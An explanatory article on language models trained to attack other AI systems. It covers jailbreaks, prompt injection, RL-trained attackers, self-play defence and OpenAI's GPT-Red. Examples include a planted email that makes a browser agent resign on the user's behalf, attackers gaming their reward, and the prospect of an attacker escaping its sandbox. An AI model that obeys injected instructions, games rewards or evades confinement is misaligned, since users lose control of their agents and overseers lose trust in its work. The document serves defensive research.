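# AI models trained to attack other AI systems: how they work and what risks they create

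## What is an attacker model, and why train one?

Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In AI, the system is usually a language model or a product built on one, and the attack is usually a piece of text. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes red-teaming from hacking by this control, because the developer typically runs the exercise and uses the results to repair the model. At first, most of the attackers were people. An attacker model is a language model that developers have trained, not merely instructed, to produce inputs that make another AI system fail. OpenAI's GPT-Red, which the company described in July 2026, is the largest published example.

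### The parts of an attack

The target is the system under attack, and the judge is the program or model that decides whether the attack worked. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as a chain. The attacker turns a harmful request into a prompt, the target answers the prompt, and the judge reads the request and the answer and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

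If the test is whether a user can get a chatbot to reveal a secret PIN, the judge can be a few lines of code that look for the digits in the reply. Deciding whether a reply is offensive or dangerous requires understanding it, so the judge is normally another language model, and it makes mistakes. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six judges on 100 exchanges that three experts had labelled. The best judge agreed with the experts' majority 88% of the time, while another missed 74% of the successful attacks.

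A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot not to write insults about named people. A user who gets it to write them by asking for lines in a comedy sketch has jailbroken it.

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them, whatever the instructions ask for. Models take in text from several parties, which developers rank by authority. The developer's own instructions come first, then the user's, and text from a web page, file or email should have no authority. In a direct injection, the user types the text. For example, a shop might tell its chatbot never to give out the staff discount code, and a customer might get the code by posing as the shop's manager.

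An indirect injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material the model reads while working for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

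Papers use these terms slightly differently. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection as above. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" only for an outsider working against the user, and "jailbreak" for a user working against the model's designer. By those definitions, the discount-code trick would be closer to a jailbreak.

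### Why people alone cannot supply the attacks

Human testers do find working attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from people in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in three weeks and succeeded 8,648 times. The prize pool was $40,000, or less than five dollars per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the contest.

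The contest's successful attacks are good value for measurement but rather few for training. They average about 16 for each pairing of a model with one of the 41 scenarios, and some pairings had none. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. This suggests that the number of attempts people could make limited the total.

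A model trained on a small collection of attacks learns to resist those attacks and little else. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The published attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One of the 12, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained on examples of prompt injection. It failed against 2% of the stock attacks in a standard test and 96% of the adapted ones.

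Collections of attacks also become outdated. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, essentially none worked, but new attacks in the same scenarios succeeded just under 4% of the time. A developer who tested only with the saved attacks would have overestimated the model's robustness.

Meanwhile, there is more to test because models increasingly act as agents that browse the web, read mail and edit code for users. "The risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows," Nikhil Kandpal, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026).

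People are still useful as attackers. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search directly with human contestants on a subset of scenarios and defences. The search succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. GPT-Red has since outscored human testers on one set of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of whole classes of attack that the model would not try. There also seems to be demand for human testers. Gray Swan, the security company behind the 2025 contest, offered $300,000 in prizes when it relaunched its arena in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

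### Where the idea came from

The idea of handing the work to a language model goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by DeepMind researchers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also served as the attacker, writing questions for the chatbot, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive replies judged the answers.

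At first the team simply prompted the attacker to list questions one might ask someone. It produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The team compared these questions with a human-written set of 2,598 opening questions.

The team then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward rose with the judge's estimate that the chatbot's reply was offensive. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of all questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker mostly asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, because such questions tended to work. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. A less aggressive setting produced questions that were roughly as difficult and varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

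So the first trained attacker already had the field's most persistent defect. More than two years later, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) described automated attackers as still prone to repeating known strategies or producing novel attacks that failed. Perez and colleagues presented their method in their summary as "one component alongside many other techniques".

### Searching, instructing and training

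Researchers now automate attacks by searching for adversarial strings, instructing an ordinary model to attack, or training a model to attack. These methods require different levels of access to the target. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's parameters and can calculate how a change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read the replies, like any customer.

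String search turns the attack into a numerical problem. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) add a run of tokens (words or fragments of words) to a request that the target would normally refuse. Their program swaps tokens and keeps the swaps that make the target more likely to begin a compliant answer. The resulting string often reads as gibberish.

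The calculation needs white-box access and many queries. Nasr and colleagues put the number at about 256,000 for a 20-token suffix, from 500 steps of 512 queries each. To attack a closed model, the attacker has to find a string that works on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. In tests by Chao and colleagues, 57% of the strings that worked on the open model Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5, and 4% worked on GPT-4.

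Instructing an ordinary model takes far fewer resources. Chao and colleagues gave an off-the-shelf model written directions to act as the attacker. After each attempt, they showed it the target's reply and the judge's verdict and asked for a better attempt. This requires only black-box access to the target. With a limit of 90 queries per request, the method worked on 48% of requests against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4.

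The same loop now runs at scale. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, across 7,826 harmful requests. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes how one operator instructed an agent, which carried out 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a mid-sized Meta model, in about three hours.

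An instructed attacker has two weaknesses. First, it has been through safety training, so it sometimes refuses to attack. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote the Llama Scout study, told Help Net Security that his team had seen this happen even when the tests were legitimate. Second, its parameters never change, so whatever it finds out about one target is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone adds it to the next set of instructions.

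Training addresses both by changing the attacker's parameters. The attacker writes an attack, the judge scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attacks more likely. Black-box access to the target is again enough, though some developers give their attackers more. The attacker can also be weaker than the target. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes attackers with 7 to 14 billion parameters that trained against OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4.1.

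Training an attacker takes many queries. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each training example, or 160 queries per example before any repetition. In return, the developer gets an attacker that has practiced before it is used on its next target.

The methods overlap. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human contestants. The search kept a pool of candidate attacks, as search methods do, but used an instructed model to propose changes to them.

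### One attempt and many

The standard measure of an attacker is its attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works, a figure that rises as the attacker gets more attempts.

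How fast it climbs is a matter of simple probability, at least in the ideal case. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts, about 63% after 100, and more than 99% after 500. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 may therefore be good enough against a person who gives up after a few attempts, but it is poor protection against a program that can make hundreds, which is much of the reason for testing with one.

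Real targets do not follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% within ten and over 99% within 100.

The gap arises because the average combines scenarios with very different odds. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt in one scenario and no chance in nine others. The average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the one vulnerable scenario, but more attempts can't raise the share of scenarios broken above 10%.

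Feng and colleagues build this into their estimate by giving each request its own probability of success, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1). For a large number of attempts N, the success rate then approaches 1 − C·N^(−α), where C and α are constants fitted to the data and a smaller α means the rate climbs more slowly. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was behind another on the first attempt but ahead by the fifteenth.

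An attacker can also do better when its attempts build on each other. Wallace and colleagues compared a model that refined its attack from one query to the next with the same model making unconnected attempts. With the same number of queries, the model succeeded more often when it refined its attack.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes July 2026 results for strong models on an indirect-injection benchmark. Claude Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

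### The hazards

The most immediate danger is that a developer will take a model to be safe because a trained attacker has stopped finding failures, when the attacker has only exhausted the attacks it can generate. Finding a large number of attacks doesn't prevent this mistake. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Nasr and colleagues write that the most any such test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

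Attack training may also have effects outside red-teaming. It rewards a general-purpose model, often a very capable one, for deceiving other systems and getting them to leak data. The model could become better at breaking into ordinary computer systems, or behave worse in unrelated settings.

An attacker model might also escape its test environment. Developers often give it tools, such as a command line for preparing attacks, and a model that has learned to look for ways around restrictions might get around the ones that confine it.

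Finally, other people could misuse the attacker or what it finds. OpenAI warned in 2024 that exposing a jailbreak not yet widely known could help bad actors. It keeps GPT-Red in-house, which keeps the model's skills away from real adversaries, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at the large AI companies, accept that criminals could use their attack algorithm. They published it anyway because they argue that secrecy would leave developers relying on defences that only appear to work.

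## How is a language model trained to attack?

Developers train an attacker by repeating a short cycle, typically for a few hundred steps. Published methods differ mainly in how they score attacks and how they respond when the attacker starts repeating itself.

### One training step

Each step begins with a goal. *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a June 2026 paper by four Microsoft researchers, describes a method called AdvGRPO, which takes its goals from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The researchers' program picks a goal at random and gives it to the attacker with written instructions that describe a strategy.

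The attacker then writes several attacks for that goal. The instructions are the same each time, but the attacks differ because a language model picks each token at random from a range of likely ones. The program runs each attack on the target, and the judge scores the replies between 0 and 1. When the Microsoft team trained attackers on their own, GPT-4.1 was both the target and the judge.

The update then makes the tokens in high-scoring attacks more likely and those in low-scoring attacks less likely. The target does not change, and the next step begins with new goals.

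An attack can also be a conversation. AdvGRPO's attacker can send up to five messages and sees each reply before writing the next. The judge scores every reply, so the attacker gets credit for the particular message that worked. SEMA, an earlier method, has the attacker write all its messages before seeing any of the target's replies.

### The objective

Over many steps, the cycle pushes the attacker towards a higher value of

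E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ · E[n(x)]

Here π is the attacker, π₀ is the model it started as, x is an attack and y is the target's reply. E is the average over the attacks the attacker writes. The developer chooses the weights β and λ. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses the first two terms. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme that includes a bonus like the third term.

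The first term is the judge's average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For each attack, the penalty takes the ratio of the attacker's probability of writing it to the starting model's, then averages the logarithm of that ratio over all attacks. Without the penalty, an attacker could learn to write nonsense that happens to score well. When Zheng and colleagues varied the components of training, they found the penalty essential.

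The size of β matters a great deal. If training worked perfectly on the first two terms, the attacker would write each attack with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) · exp(r̄(x) / β)

where r̄(x) is the attack's average score. Take one attack that always succeeds and another that always fails. With β = 1, training would make the first about 2.7 times likelier relative to the second. With β = 0.1, the factor would be about 22,000. Two attacks that succeed equally often would keep the odds they started with, so in principle an attacker can become effective and remain varied.

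The third term, n(x), is a bonus for novelty. A common version converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and lowers the reward for attacks close to earlier ones. Gibberish also counts as novel by this measure, so Zheng and colleagues add a gibberish detector and use its output as a constraint.

### Learning from a group of attempts

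A score of 0.5 might be excellent for a difficult goal and poor for an easy one. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that became known for improving mathematical reasoning, deals with this by comparing attacks on the same goal. It gives each attack an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four attacks score 0, 0, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each failure gets an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58, and the success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. The program uses these numbers as weights when it makes the successful attack more likely and the failures less likely, so the success has three times the weight of each failure. The program also limits how much one batch can change the probability of each token.

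If all four attacks fail, the standard deviation of their rewards is zero, so AdvGRPO sets every advantage to zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. This is a serious problem when the target is strong. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, about 96% of groups of four will contain only failures.

Graded scores help because some failed attacks usually come closer to working than others. Suppose the judge gives partial credit and the four attacks score 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0. The advantages are then about −0.82, 0, +1.63 and −0.82, so training pushes the attacker toward the third attack even though none of the four worked.

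Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. Scores of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0 produce almost the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 0, so a small quirk in the judge's scoring can affect the attacker's training as much as a real success.

Some of the partial credit in AdvGRPO comes from a second score, which rates the attack instead of the reply. It measures whether the attack pursues the goal, follows the assigned strategy and makes sense. The attacker can therefore learn even when the target refuses everything. The score drops to zero if the attack contains features such as code blocks or numbered lists, which usually mean the attacker has begun answering the harmful request itself.

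Attackers that reason before writing get a third score, for their reasoning. Such models often write that the task is adversarial and then hold back, so reasoning that ends this way scores zero. The program standardises each kind of score separately before adding them. Otherwise, a score that varies a lot between attacks would outweigh one that varies little.

### How much training adds

The Microsoft team measured success as the percentage of goals for which GPT-4.1 gave a harmful reply. Their best attacker, built on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B and allowed five messages, succeeded on 90% of held-out AdvBench goals and 91% of goals from HarmBench, a benchmark they did not use in training. The same model with the same instructions but no attack training succeeded on about 59% and 60%, respectively.

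Smaller models gained more. Qwen2.5-7B went from 27.5% to 90% on AdvBench. A 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, limited to one message, went from 0% to 79%.

Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker, because it still has to learn which attacks work. The team tested several "uncensored" models, and they did poorly. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to drop its safeguards succeeded on about 12% of goals in the ordinary multi-message setting. An uncensored Qwen2.5-14B reached 52.5% on AdvBench, compared with 59% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B.

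The trained attacker also did well against Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, three smaller models not used in its training. Its multi-message attacks succeeded on 82% to 92.5% of goals. A SEMA attacker built on the same 14B model did better on AdvBench against two of the three, but worse on HarmBench against all three. Since both attackers were trained on AdvBench goals, the team takes this as a sign that seeing the target's replies helps an attacker handle unfamiliar goals.

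### Why attackers repeat themselves

These success rates don't measure how many different weaknesses an attacker has found. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 would have scored well even though it repeatedly generated questions about being invisible.

In practice, the attacker loses variety even though the objective allows it, because the program can only reinforce attacks that the attacker has written. Once one type of attack starts to earn rewards, the attacker writes more of it and less of everything else, so it is less likely to find alternatives. Zheng and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the attacker finds a few rewarding forms and exploits them without exploring further.

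Yun and colleagues found that attacks that seemed diverse by embedding distance, a standard measure of variety, were concentrated in a few categories of harm. Three examples from one attacker all asked, in different words, for help locating someone's home or whereabouts. The team proposed also measuring how widely attacks are spread across categories of harm.

### Rewarding variety

OpenAI researchers tried to build variety into the task by splitting it into choosing goals and achieving them (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). An ordinary language model wrote a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. For example, if the goal was to make the target urge the user to exercise daily, the judge would check whether the reply did so.

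Separate questions made it possible to train on indirect prompt injection, where no single test of a reply would work because the same reply could be a proper answer to one user and evidence of a hijacked model for another.

The attacker then made five attempts at each goal in training and ten in testing. It could see its earlier attempts, and its reward depended on both whether a new attempt succeeded and how much it differed from the earlier ones. To keep differences in subject matter from counting as variety, the team removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal and compared the rest, which they treated as style.

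The reward was the product of its parts, so an attack that scored very low on one part earned little overall. One part penalised length, because attacker models had made their attacks look more original by adding arbitrary text.

The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The results below are for 654 held-out jailbreak goals. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

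| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning with an earlier novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt at a time in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

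The full method's attacks succeeded somewhat less often than those from ordinary training but were far more varied. However, these success rates come from a general moderation model that checks for unsafe content. When the team checked whether the replies met the assigned goals, only 15% did for the attacker trained on one attempt at a time, and 3% for those trained on several. The training reward had averaged the goal-specific score with the moderation score, and the attackers had mostly learned to raise the moderation score. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

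Indirect injection is a cleaner test because success depended only on the goal-specific question. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time. Training on several attempts raised this to 42%. With the style reward added, the rate was 35%, and the attacks were again more varied in style. The team trained these attackers on injections in web pages and tested them on injections in the output of software tools.

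### Hardening the target as training goes on

Another way to get varied attacks is to stop rewarding the ones the attacker has already found. Yun and colleagues train the attacker for a while, collect the attacks that work, and fine-tune the target to refuse them, so those attacks no longer earn a reward. They then reset the attacker to its starting parameters, so that it doesn't keep favoring the old attacks, and begin another round. Because the target learns to refuse the easy attacks first, the attacker has to find harder ones in later rounds.

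The attacker was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and the four targets had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The main comparison was with a GFlowNet, a method that trains the attacker to produce attacks in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring ones. Both methods trained their attackers with the same number of queries.

The team then hardened one copy of a target with each method's attacks and tested it against the other method's. Of the new method's attacks, 31.28% got past the target hardened with GFlowNet attacks, while 0.07% of the GFlowNet attacks got past the target hardened with the new method's. The paper's headline gain of more than 400 times is the ratio of these two figures. It compares how well each set of attacks covers the other, and doesn't mean that the new attacker is 400 times as likely to succeed against a given model.

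The defensive results are easier to interpret. The team pooled attacks from all the methods and averaged the results over the four targets. Targets hardened with the new method's attacks resisted 99.7% of the pool, compared with 91.0% for the GFlowNet and 81.5% for a basic form of reinforcement learning. Unhardened targets resisted 39.6%.

The attacks also helped defend larger models. The team collected 1,024 attacks against the 1.5B target and used them to fine-tune nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. These models then resisted between 97.5% and 99.4% of the attacks in the pool. Llama-3.3-70B resisted 99.3%, compared with 70.5% when the team fine-tuned it on GFlowNet attacks instead.

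Hardening the target added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training, or roughly 6%. The variety of attacks levelled off after five rounds. The hardened 1.5B target did about as well as before on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those tests do not measure whether it had started refusing harmless questions, a common side effect of training a model to refuse.

### Searching for strategies

A third approach trains the attacker to invent general strategies instead of individual prompts. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses two copies of Vicuna-7B. The first proposes a strategy, and the second applies it to a particular harmful request. Training updates only the first. A successful strategy should work on many requests, so it reveals more about the target than one successful prompt does.

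Strategies that work are rare, so the team added two checks that run before the program contacts the target. If the strategy repeats an earlier one, or the rewritten request no longer asks for the original thing, the program ends the attempt and applies a penalty.

The other shortcut uses a weakened copy of the target to give partial reward to some attacks that fail on the real target. The team made the copy by fine-tuning the target on harmful answers. An attack scores 0 if the weakened copy replies safely, 1 if only the weakened copy gives a harmful answer, and 2 if the real target does too.

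The copy must not be too weak. The team trained a series of copies on increasing amounts of harmful data and looked for attacks that succeeded against one copy but failed against a weaker one. A sudden rise in such attacks suggested that the data had begun to damage the model in general, so the team used the last copy before the rise.

Auto-RT had the highest success rate against 13 of 16 models on requests that the attacker had not trained on. The success rates are averages for the 100 best strategies, so they overstate how well a typical strategy works, whichever method produced it. Against Vicuna 7B, Auto-RT reached 56%, compared with 32% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Against Llama 2 7B, the figures were 13.5% and 0.5%. Auto-RT did much less well against R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist attack. Including a few examples in the attacker's instructions worked better against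 R2D2 than any of the trained methods.

Fine-tuning a weakened copy requires access to the target's parameters. Auto-RT treated two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, as closed and weakened them with examples in their input instead. It succeeded about 15% of the time against each, compared with about 5% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

The advantage of searching broadly is clearest after the defender has responded. In the first round, AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks, had an average success rate of 55% across the 16 models, compared with 38% for Auto-RT. The team then defended the models against each method's first-round attacks and attacked again. AutoDAN's success rate fell to 18%, while Auto-RT's stayed at 38%.

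### Training attacker and defender together

Yun and colleagues update the target a few times during training. Joint training updates the target throughout, so the attacker always faces a target that has learned from its recent attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with self-play, a form of joint training.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The model first rewrites a request as an attack, then answers it as the defender. In each role, it can reason privately before it writes, and the opponent sees only the final text.

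The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The defender gains when its reply is harmless and loses when the reply is harmful. It also gains by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker can win by disguising one so that the defender refuses it. This keeps the defender from winning by refusing everything, which is a real risk. Latent adversarial training, a rival method that the team tested on Llama 3.1 8B, stopped nearly all harmful replies but cut the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

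#### What the equilibrium result guarantees

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt at the game's Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

The proof works by contradiction. Assume that an unsafe reply scores −1 for the defender and a refusal scores at least 0. Suppose that, at equilibrium, some prompt still gets an unsafe reply. The attacker could send that prompt every time and give the defender a score of −1. An equilibrium attacker must do at least that well, so the defender's score must already be −1. But the defender could raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

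The result assumes an attacker that can send any prompt, including ones no real attacker would think of. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, so the theorem doesn't protect against the judge's mistakes. The paper acknowledges that the theorem also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium.

An appendix applies the theorem to a version of the game that matches the training more closely, in which the defender must not refuse harmless requests. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this rule forbids. The argument still works if some permitted defender answers harmless requests and never replies unsafely. This is a stronger assumption because it takes for granted that the kind of model the training is meant to produce can exist.

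#### What happened to the model's safety

The team trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Learning to attack did not make them less safe as defenders. The success rate of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark fell from 74% to 37% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 67.5% to 21% for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest percentage reductions came on plainly worded harmful requests, which already rarely succeeded. On one benchmark, Llama's rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

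These figures fall far short of the theorem's perfect defender, even though the defenders were winning nearly every exchange with their own attackers by the end of training. Beating attacks that a model generates itself is evidently much easier than beating all attacks. X-Teaming, an automated method that plans attacks over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time against the trained Qwen2.5-14B, down from 76%.

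Training against a live attacker did help, though. The team compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, giving both the same additional training to preserve conversational quality. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 37% of the time against the self-play model and 50.5% of the time against the model trained on fixed attacks. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks shared online, the two models' results were almost the same.

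Without that additional training, self-play cut the WildJailbreak figure further, to 27%, but the model's score on a test of conversational quality fell from 37 to 21.

Self-play also kept the attacks more varied. When the team trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Private reasoning seems to have mattered, since self-play without it produced the least varied attacks.

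#### Two models instead of one

Other teams use separate models for the two roles. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, presented AdvGame, the best known of these methods compared below. AdvGame trains on pairs of better and worse outputs because its developers found GRPO unstable when both models were learning.

The Microsoft team got GRPO to work with two models by first training the attacker alone. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so if both models start untrained, the defender soon wins almost every time. The resulting groups of identical scores give neither model much to learn from. After the attacker's head start, the team trained the two models in turn, switching every ten steps, and mixed harmless requests into the defender's training.

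The team compared defenders that all started as Qwen2.5-7B. The first four columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful reply. The last column gives the percentage of harmless XSTest benchmark requests that the model answered.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
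| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO with a 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO with a 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

AdvGame is the safest defender here, though it refuses many more harmless requests than AdvGRPO does. The larger AdvGRPO attacker produced the safer defender, but on a different set of harmless requests, from WildJailbreak, the share answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8%.

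The Self-RedTeam row may be unfair to that method. The Microsoft team took the row's figures from Paulus and colleagues, but Liu, Jiang and colleagues report quite different ones for the same starting model. In the July 2026 version of their paper, DAN attacks succeeded 22% of the time and the model answered 96% of XSTest's harmless requests, although WildJailbreak attacks succeeded more often, at 49%.

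The evidence for giving the attacker a head start is also weaker than the averages suggest. Without the head start, the average WildJailbreak rate rose from about 22% to 32%, but the 32% comes from three training runs with a standard deviation of 17 points.

Joint training has not solved mode collapse. AdvGRPO's attackers settled on a narrow set of approaches, and the Microsoft team suspects that this is why its defenders remained weak against DAN. The team tried two techniques that keep a model's choice of tokens more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can vary its wording while still using the same strategy. The researchers suggest adding a reward for strategies that differ from earlier ones, similar to what Beutel and colleagues tried in 2024.

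## How does OpenAI's GPT-Red work, and how strong is it?

The academic teams that trained attacker and defender together worked mostly with small models, and their attackers wrote chat messages. OpenAI has applied the idea to its best models, which also browse the web, read email and edit code. It has focused on prompt injection. The company described a forerunner of GPT-Red in December 2025.

### The attacker built for Atlas

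OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model aimed only at ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can look at pages, click and type on the user's behalf. An instruction hidden in an email or web page could lead that agent to send money or forward private documents.

OpenAI trained the attacker, itself a frontier language model, by reinforcement learning. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator. The simulator ran the browser agent as if it had come across the draft, then returned a full record of the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacker could revise and retest the draft several times before choosing a final version.

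The reasoning is probably the most useful part of that record. The attacker can't tell from a verdict of "failed" alone whether the agent spotted the injection, misread it or never read it. OpenAI doesn't show users this reasoning, so outsiders who attack the same agent have less information. The company wanted that imbalance because an in-house attacker that sees more than outsiders is more likely to find the weaknesses first.

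In OpenAI's main example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found the email, took the instruction as genuine and resigned on the user's behalf, without ever writing the reply.

According to OpenAI, the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps, and some of its strategies had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. But it published no attack success rates from before or after the training, so it's hard to tell how much the training helped.

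### What GPT-Red can change and see

GPT-Red can be used against different products. Wallace and colleagues let it change either a single tool response or a small set of ordinary files in the target's environment. A tool response is what the target gets back when it runs a search, opens an email or calls some other program. GPT-Red might replace one result when the target searches the web, or alter a downloaded market report when the target is making slides. It can't change privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions for a coding agent, because a real outsider normally couldn't either.

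Each attempt has a goal, such as getting the target to send simulated private data to an outside address, run untrusted code or delete a directory. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it is about to alter. It can also query the target a limited number of times. It sometimes gets back the full record of what the target did, and it often gets the probabilities that the target assigned to its tokens, which can show that a failed attack came close.

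The limits on what GPT-Red can edit are realistic, but it gets more information than a real attacker usually would. Someone who plants text on a web page rarely knows what the user has just asked, and can't read the agent's private reasoning. A developer looking for weaknesses should err towards giving the attacker too much information, but this means that GPT-Red's success rates are not estimates of what criminals would achieve.

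### How it queries the target

The harness gives GPT-Red a command line and a tool for sending attacks to the target. GPT-Red writes an attack in a file and gives the harness the file's location. The harness puts the attack in the designated place, lets the target continue from there and returns the result, along with feedback from judge models. When GPT-Red rates an attack good enough or runs out of time, it submits one file, and only that attack counts.

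Because GPT-Red works in files, it can change one sentence of an attack without rewriting the rest, and it can write programs that fill in templates or combine strategies.

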